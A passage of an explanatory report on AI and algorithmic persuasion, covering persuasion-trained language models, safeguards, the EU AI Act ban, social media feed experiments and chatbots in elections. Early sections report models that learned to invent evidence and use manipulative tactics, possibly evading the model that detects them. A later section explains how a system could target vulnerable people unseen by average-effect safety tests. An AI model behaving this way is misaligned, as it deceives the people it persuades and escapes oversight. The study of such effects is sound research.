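False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in the judge's belief, but some honest strategies, including logical arguments, were also positively associated with it. Training could reinforce any strategy that worked, and the reward did not favour dishonesty as such.

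Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes, because training made the models worse at identifying which of their own claims the evidence did not support, especially when they played the prosecutor. A model that cannot identify a fact it has invented is not lying in the ordinary sense, although the effect on a listener may be the same.

Wei and colleagues tested several safeguards. The table shows results for the smaller prosecutor first and the larger one second.

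| Safeguard | Change in the use of manipulative strategies |
|---|---|
| List permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt | Down 6% and 14% before training for persuasion, but the benefit faded during it |
| Add examples of clean arguments by a stronger model | Down 45% and 16% before training for persuasion, but much of the benefit faded during it |
| Combine the list and examples with a penalty for each manipulative strategy | Down 72% and 61% after 200 training steps |
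| Train the prosecutor to recognise invented claims | Almost no change |

In the last result, the prosecutor became almost perfect at spotting invented claims but kept making them. The ability to detect false claims does not stop a model from using them if the reward still favours doing so.

The combined approach worked best, but it limited how persuasive the models became. Training with it increased the change in the judge's belief by 31% and 49%, compared with roughly 76% and 132% for training from the basic prompt without penalties. The penalties reduced pressure tactics more than false or distorted claims. The penalties also relied on another model to detect violations, so a prosecutor could in principle learn tactics that model misses, as the booking chatbot did.

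Inventing evidence was unusually easy in the game because the judge could not check the record and no defence lawyer challenged the prosecutor. A person might become suspicious of a sixth surprising fact, or might be just as easy to fool. In the British political experiments, false claims did not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. The direct reward for lying may therefore be weaker with people, but rewarding persuasion could still encourage a chatbot to make more claims than it can support.

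Experiments on people suggest that training for persuasion works, but not nearly as well as it did on Wei and colleagues' judge. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions. The researchers had first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing persuasive tasks. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

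With about 167 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that last gain would run from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The British reward model learned from far more data and did make small open models more persuasive.

### How noise limits learning

A judge that reports its belief after every argument gives a system unusually clear feedback. People's answers vary for many reasons that have nothing to do with the message. A standard formula shows how many people an experiment needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two messages:

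**People per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²**

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 10,000 people in each group (15.7 × 25²).

Personalisation depends on differences between people, which are harder to measure than average effects. If message A beats message B by 1 point on average, but by 1.25 points among anxious people and 0.75 among calm people, statisticians call the half-point gap between those two advantages an interaction. Measuring it means splitting the same participants into four groups instead of two, which doubles the uncertainty. The gap is also half the size of the average advantage, so together these require an estimate four times as precise. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so the experiment needs 16 times as many people, raising the total from about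 20,000 to more than 300,000.

Learning what works for one individual is harder still. Even if a person's answers varied by only 5 points from one message to the next for unrelated reasons, a system would need nearly 800 messages, split evenly between two types, to reliably detect a 1-point difference in their effects. By then the person's views may have changed, and they would probably be tired of the subject.

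The main reply is that a commercial system can pool data from millions of people and apply what it learns to anyone who resembles them, so it does not have to learn about each person separately. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If only one in a thousand of them rated a reply, the company would collect 500,000 ratings a week, more than the number of people in the interaction example.

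A system can also act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need, using whichever message is ahead so far and switching later if another does better. If the true difference between two messages is 1 point and the standard deviation is 25, testing each on 1,000 people would identify the better one about 81% of the time. Testing each on only 100 people would identify it about 61% of the time, which is still better than guessing, and a wrong choice would lose only a point.

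A system can find a large effect in a small group more easily if it can recognise who belongs to that group. Suppose a manipulative message moves 2% of people by 20 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.4 points, and a safety test that measured only the average effect would need about 61,000 people in each comparison group to detect it reliably. A system that had already identified the vulnerable people would need only about 25 of them in each comparison group. Searching through thousands of possible cues to identify them would take more data, but the example shows how a system could learn to target vulnerable people while an ordinary test detected no effect.

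Pooling data also has limits. Platforms collect far more clicks and ratings than measurements of belief, and collecting more of them will not reveal what changes minds. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. A system could therefore realistically learn from pooled data what gets a response from broad types of people, but this does not show that it can learn how to produce a chosen belief in a particular person.

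### What the EU ban requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must apply:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
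4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The harm need not have happened yet.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. A company could therefore break the law by releasing a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, although the research itself is exempt. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban if the company took suitable precautions.

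Proving the effect on people is harder. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is evidence that training made a chatbot too agreeable, but not that its flattery impaired anyone's decisions or was likely to cause significant harm. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. For highly personalised manipulation, they may consider particular individuals instead, which matters if a system behaves well towards 98% of its users.

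The ban is less suited to small effects on large populations. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and minor influence. They treat the number of people affected as relevant, but always require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant". A system that moved ten million voters by one point each would probably not meet that standard, even if it changed the result of an election.

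Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

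## How social media feeds affect emotions across a population

Social media feeds are the closest real example of an algorithm acting on the feelings of millions of people. Companies usually design feeds to keep people on the platform, but emotional posts often get the most responses, so a feed could change a population's mood unintentionally. Researchers have tested this by changing what real users see, or by paying them to stay off the platform.

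### How a feed ranks posts

Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, with the newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, which means responses such as likes, replies and time spent watching. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It gathers posts it could show the user, often including some from accounts the user does not follow.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
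3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects how much the company values that response, then adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

**Score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …**

Suppose a company ranks posts by giving likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 0.5% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.15. A political insult has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.34 and appears first, even though the user is less likely to like it. The formula doesn't measure emotion, so a furious reply counts as much as a delighted one. This kind of ranking promotes anger only if anger makes people respond.

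### Engagement ranking and anger

Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

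The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier by 0.27. Among political tweets, the differences were larger, at 0.75 for anger expressed by the author and 0.37 for anger felt by the reader. The algorithm's selection also slightly increased readers' sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking systems partly by whether people come back.

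Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political tweets. People's responses to tweets are therefore an unreliable guide to what they want to see, at least in politics. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, the feed became less angry. It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, but about as much hostility towards that side as before. Feeds based on what people say they want might be more pleasant but more one-sided.

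These ratings measure how people felt immediately after reading a single tweet, when a survey asked them about it. Someone could feel briefly angry many times a day and still be in their usual mood by the evening.

### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 to test whether emotions spread through the feed. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer of the negative ones.

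Each time someone loaded their feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the person. People could still find the omitted posts on their friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the positive and negative words that people wrote in their own posts.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words, as a share of all words | Change in negative words, as a share of all words |
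|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

Even the largest change was only one positive word in every thousand. About 620,000 people posted during the week, and they wrote roughly 200 words each, so the group that saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word for every five people. The four effects were between about 0.01 and 0.02 standard deviations. (The paper gives one of them as 0.001, but its test statistic implies about 0.01.)

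Withholding positive posts also made people write 3.3% fewer words in total. A social media company may care more about this drop than about the change in tone, because its feed depends on people posting.

It is unclear whether anyone's mood changed. A program that counts words can treat "not happy" as positive. People may also have written less cheerfully because good news seemed out of place beside their friends' gloomier posts. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying their friends' words, since those who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words. They also cite earlier research in which similar word counts correlated with how people said they felt, but they did not ask these users about their mood. Two hundred words are a poor sample of a person's week, so the effect on mood could be larger than the effect on words, or there could be none.

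The experiment became notorious mainly because the users did not know they were in it. The researchers said that everyone had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, responded to the criticism with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that a private company did not have to follow the American rules for research on people, but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The small effect does not settle that dispute, because Facebook had tried to alter the emotions of hundreds of thousands of people without telling them and could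 not have known beforehand how strongly they would react.

### Moving hostile political posts up and down

A more recent experiment obtained participants' consent and asked them directly how they felt. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans who used X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties.

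The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved these hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. The changes lasted a week, and people occasionally rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in surveys inside the feed.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
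| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |

Feelings of calm and excitement did not detectably change. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. A hidden change in ranking can therefore shift an audience's anger in a chosen direction. This is closer to the mind-control claim than anything in the Facebook experiment. However, the effect was small, and the researchers chose which posts to move based on the posts' political content, without learning what angered each person.

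Reducing and increasing exposure to hostile posts had effects of about the same size, although the first experiment cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The added posts may have been unusually noticeable, but the estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

After the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they remembered feeling each emotion on social media during the previous week. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But that question covered the same week in which the in-feed surveys found a difference. The 5-point change may instead have been too small for people to remember, or for a question with only five possible answers to detect.

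### Experiments that lasted weeks or months

Before the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran much larger tests on Facebook and Instagram. In separate experiments, they replaced the ranked feed with the newest posts first, removed posts that other users had reshared, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation or other political attitudes. The newest-first feed substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, so at least in that experiment, the result was not due to a weak change in the feed. These findings concern political views and provide little evidence about mood.

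*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that turning off a ranking algorithm may be a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policies and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, while those who switched the other way did not detectably change.

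The ranked feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing after those users turned ranking off. This explanation fits the data, but the people who had chosen the newest-first feed before the experiment, only about a quarter of participants, may also respond differently from the rest.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being. For people who moved to the ranked feed, well-being was an estimated 0.03 standard deviations worse, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.10. A large average harm over seven weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

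In the longest of these trials, Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative ranking systems. Some of these promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, one selected political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added reliable news. Together, the systems reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

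People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the systems that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, an account of the same trial, suggests that reading more about the other side may be "just kind of a downer" even when it reduces hostility.

The trial could have missed an emotional effect because the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones, and because only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

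### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed people's feeds instead of rearranging them. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and was part of Meta's 2020 research. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

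Leaving Facebook improved a combined score of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. In an exploratory analysis, the largest Instagram effect was among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people aged 35 and over.

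An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Among 100 million users, that would be 3.8 million people. By comparison, a large meta-analysis of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations.

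The trial did not isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because people who left the platform also lost its advertisements, groups and news from friends. Some of these may have improved their mood and others may have worsened it, so a small average effect could conceal larger effects in both directions. People also did not take a complete break from social media. Participants who let the researchers track their phones spent about three-quarters of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, on other apps.

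Seven earlier trials, in which people gave up at least one platform for a week or more, found a larger average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, but they had far fewer participants and much less precise estimates. In all such trials, people know they have left and may report feeling better because they expect to. The 2020 trial's participants were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it and it included only those willing to leave for $25 a week. The most attached users may therefore be missing.

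### The effects on a common scale

The next table gives the main emotional results in standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues reported changes in points, so the conversion assumes that anger ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Study | Change | What researchers measured | Size of effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets instead of the newest | Anger immediately after reading a tweet | 0.27 |
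| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | Anger while using the feed | About 0.20 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Five extra weeks without Facebook | Emotional state over four weeks | 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Five extra weeks without Instagram | Emotional state over four weeks | 0.04 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of ranked posts | Well-being at the end | 0.03 (not significant) |
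| Kramer and colleagues | Fewer positive posts for a week | Positive words in people's own posts | 0.02 |

Feeds affected how people felt while looking at them much more than how they felt over several weeks. This is what one would expect if most reactions to posts fade quickly and work, health and family affect general mood more than feeds do.

The comparison is only rough. In Milli and colleagues' study, a standard deviation measures how much reactions vary from one tweet to another, while in Allcott and colleagues' study it measures how much people differ in their usual emotional state. The studies also changed different things, and leaving a platform removes what people enjoy about it as well as what irritates them.

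### What experiments on individuals can miss

Almost all of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few people on a platform, so participants kept reading posts by people whose own feeds had not changed. If a company made everyone's feed less angry, people might write calmer posts, which would make feeds calmer still.

A simple model shows how much this could add. Suppose that when everyone around a person changes by one unit, the person changes by a further *k* units. The effects then build on one another:

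**Total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − k)**

If *k* is 0.5, the total effect is twice the direct effect. If *k* is 0.9, the total effect is ten times the direct effect, and an experiment on individuals would miss 90% of the total.

The Facebook experiment gives a rough estimate of *k* for emotional language. Withholding about half of friends' positive posts reduced people's own use of positive words by 2% or 3%, which suggests that *k* is around 0.05. At that value, contagion between friends would make the total effect only about 5% larger than the direct one. The estimate has all the problems of counting words over a single week, but *k* would have to be many times higher for contagion to turn a tiny effect into a large one.

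The people who write popular posts could have more influence than ordinary users. If angry posts reach more people, politicians, journalists and influencers have a reason to write angrier ones. Their posts also appear in newest-first feeds, so comparing those feeds with ranked ones would understate the effect of ranking. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their ranking systems to reduce hostility more if a whole platform adopted them. They could not test this, because only the company that runs a platform can change the feeds of entire cities or countries and compare them with others.

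Effects may also build up slowly. If a feed worsened people's mood by a further 0.01 standard deviations every month, a seven-week experiment would almost certainly miss the effect, but it would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years. The effect might stop growing, though, if people got used to the feed or stopped reading the accounts that upset them. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. If so, their six-month trial captured most of the individual response. That trial's effect on hostility was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, although the two trials changed feeds in different ways.

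Some evidence comes from whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had access with students who did not. Because many students at a college joined around the same time, their estimate includes effects that spread from one student to another. Allcott and colleagues report that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This effect is small, though about 40% larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the study could not measure how ranking affects a community.

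If an experiment could not have detected an effect, we still don't know how large the effect is. The experiment gives no reason to think the effect is large, or even harmful, since changes that spread through a network could also offset the direct effect. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public debate blames algorithms and social media for problems such as polarisation far more confidently than the research justifies.

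Long-term trends alone cannot show how much social media affects emotions across a population. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, as social media spread. People of this age who left Instagram for five weeks in an election year got a benefit about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn that this does not mean Instagram caused 17% of the rise, because a five-week break may have little in common with a generation growing up with the app.

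## From experiments to influence in the real world

A social media company that changes its feed already has its users' attention, but someone who wants to change minds with a chatbot first has to get people to talk to it. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, so they measure how a conversation affects someone who has it, but not how many people would choose to have it.

### Getting people into a conversation

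Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. To test the first step, they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when the advertisement offered $1 for a chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot.

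Campaigns that use AI to text voters report similar figures. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, an AI assistant supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, and just over 10,000 replied, which is also about 0.9%. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another 2026 campaign in which 1.7% of voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

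One firm gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But its 2.5 million texts had led to only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, while the chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. Using the median would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter.

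Ben Tappin, who worked on the microtargeting and chatbot experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. A popular post may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but a good message is rarely a hundred times as persuasive as an average one. A chatbot that moves 10,000 people by 10 points has half the total effect of an advertisement that moves two million people by a tenth of a point.

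### Do people choose to discuss politics with AI?

A campaign would not need to recruit people to talk to a chatbot if they already discussed politics with the one they usually use. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a survey of 1,892 people in May 2026, 15% of voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. But only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Conversations about politics, public policy or social issues of any kind made up 5.75%.

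These figures can both be right, because the survey counts people and the Claude data counts conversations. Someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot and asks about a candidate in one of them has used AI for political information, but only 0.5% of their conversations were about the election. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that people mostly want information rather than recommendations, and that they ask for more of it as elections approach.

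The Claude figures come from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the best test so far of whether a chatbot can persuade people during ordinary use. The researchers built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This version ran for eight weeks. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

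| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Velez and colleagues call the 0.034 effect statistically significant because they tested only for movement in the intended direction. It would fall just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test.

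The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, but after five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to hidden persuasion had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics on everyone's home page, yet 40% still had not encountered it by the end. Immigration accounted for only 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%.

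Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received a persuasive message because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The persuasive messages were much shorter under the hidden instruction, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

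Timing probably also contributed. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but someone might have read a hidden message weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a message in the previous 24 hours, the effect on those who received one was about 0.14 standard deviations. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

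### Trust, commitment and rival messages

In the eight-week experiment, participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary customers would have stopped using the assistant.

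Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to reduce its influence more than telling them it is an AI. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot that said it was human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy issues where AI had previously had especially large effects. North Dakota and California require campaigns that use a virtual assistant to text people to say so in the first message. If these results apply to campaign texts, also requiring campaigns to disclose the assistant's purpose might protect voters better.

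Disclosing the use of AI could still lose a campaign goodwill or replies. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain penalise political outreach for using AI as well as for trying to persuade them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which AI disclaimers made voters significantly more distrustful of videos, whether the videos were real or fake.

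Even a message that people read and trust may do little if they have already made up their minds. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an analysis of 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Early contact sometimes changed people's views, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

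None of those campaigns used a modern chatbot, and a long conversation with AI may be more persuasive than a short one on a doorstep. But the pattern is similar in the AI experiments, where chatbots changed people's views far more on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the presidential race.

Voters also hear from the opposing campaign. Suppose one campaign gets 1.7% of voters to talk to its chatbot and its opponent gets 1.2%. If the two chatbots are equally persuasive and their effects add up, only the difference of 0.5 percentage points affects the result. Equal access to AI may not produce equal persuasion, though. In later tests of newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were substantially more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

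### How long the change lasts

Several experiments contacted people again after their conversations.

| Study and persuader | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | One month | Not shown | Not shown | 36% and 42% in two sets of conversations |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude | Five weeks | 0.36 points out of 5 | 0.21 | 57% |
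| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI | Five to ten months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 | 14% |
| The same study, human persuaders | Five to ten months | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |

These experiments show that AI can change attitudes for months, but most of the effect disappears. The confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the lasting effect could be very small. The researchers had not planned this follow-up before the experiments, and about two-thirds of the original participants took part in it. People were as likely to return after talking to an AI as after talking to a human, which makes it less likely that dropout explains the AI's lead.

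The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank to 40% of its size each month, 12.9 points would fall to 0.13 after five months and almost nothing after ten. The measured effect was 1.9 points, so a small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest. This comparison combines different models and issues, so it is only a rough guide.

Effects on behaviour may also fade. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

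The fading of persuasive effects matters much more to anyone who wants to change what a population believes for years than to a campaign that talks to voters in the final week before an election.

### What this means for a whole population

Reach and fading can be combined in one calculation:

**Average effect on everyone contacted = share who have the conversation × effect on those people**

Replacing the immediate effect with the later one shows how much would remain after five to ten months. The table uses the figures of 12.9 and 1.9 points from the contest between AI and human persuaders.

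| Scenario | Share who have the conversation | Average effect immediately, in points | After five to ten months, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies to a text has a full conversation | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Only 15% of those who reply have a full conversation | 0.26% | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Half the public has a full conversation | 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

These results depend on several assumptions:

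- People who reply to a campaign's text are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. In practice, they may be more interested in politics and have firmer views.
- A text has no effect on people who don't reply. It could annoy some and remind others to vote.
- Every conversation pushes in the same direction, and nobody hears a reply from the other side.
- People don't pass the arguments on to friends. If they did, the total effect could be larger.

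The 12.9-point effect also concerns British policy issues, whereas a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. With an effect of that size, a 1.7% reply rate would produce an average shift of only 0.07 points. A point on an attitude scale is also not the same as a percentage point of votes. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation moved attitudes by about 12% of the scale's range but raised support for the monthly payment by 21 percentage points, probably because many people were near the middle of the scale.

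The last scenario would require half of all American adults to spend a total of about 30 million hours talking to the AI, based on the contest's median conversation length of 14 minutes. Finding enough people willing to talk might be harder than paying for the conversations. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a shorter conversation on a survey platform at $2.39, which would come to about $310 million for 130 million people. But the platform had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. On Meta's platforms, they estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million people would lead to only 1.1 million conversations.

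### AI in recent elections

In May 2024, WIRED reported that parties in India's election had made more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices in the two months before voting began, citing an estimate from a large business messaging company. Such calls could greet voters by name in a politician's voice and in the voter's own language. The number of calls shows how cheaply campaigns could contact people, but not whether the calls changed anyone's vote.

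The researchers Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected widely forwarded messages from WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India, several months before the election. They reported in Nature in 2024 that only about 1% of these messages contained AI-generated material.

After the American election later that year, an expert told PolitiFact that "this was not 'the AI election'". False claims spread widely, but mostly through familiar methods such as text posts and videos taken out of context.

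By the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns were using AI in at least three ways:

- **Advertisements:** in September, Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that many candidates were using AI to improve their own image and attack opponents. Tadepalli puts spending on AI-generated advertisements at a minimum of $187 million, about 90% of it by Republicans.
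- **Simulated voters:** Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns testing advertisements on AI agents that stand in for voters in a particular area. This could help a campaign choose better messages without the public ever talking to an AI.
- **Text conversations:** one company, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its 2026 goal of 100 when NPR interviewed its chief executive in July. According to NPR, a person almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

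A Democratic campaign also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots also recorded what voters cared about, which a campaign could use in later messages even if the conversations changed nobody's mind.

After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising.

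### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

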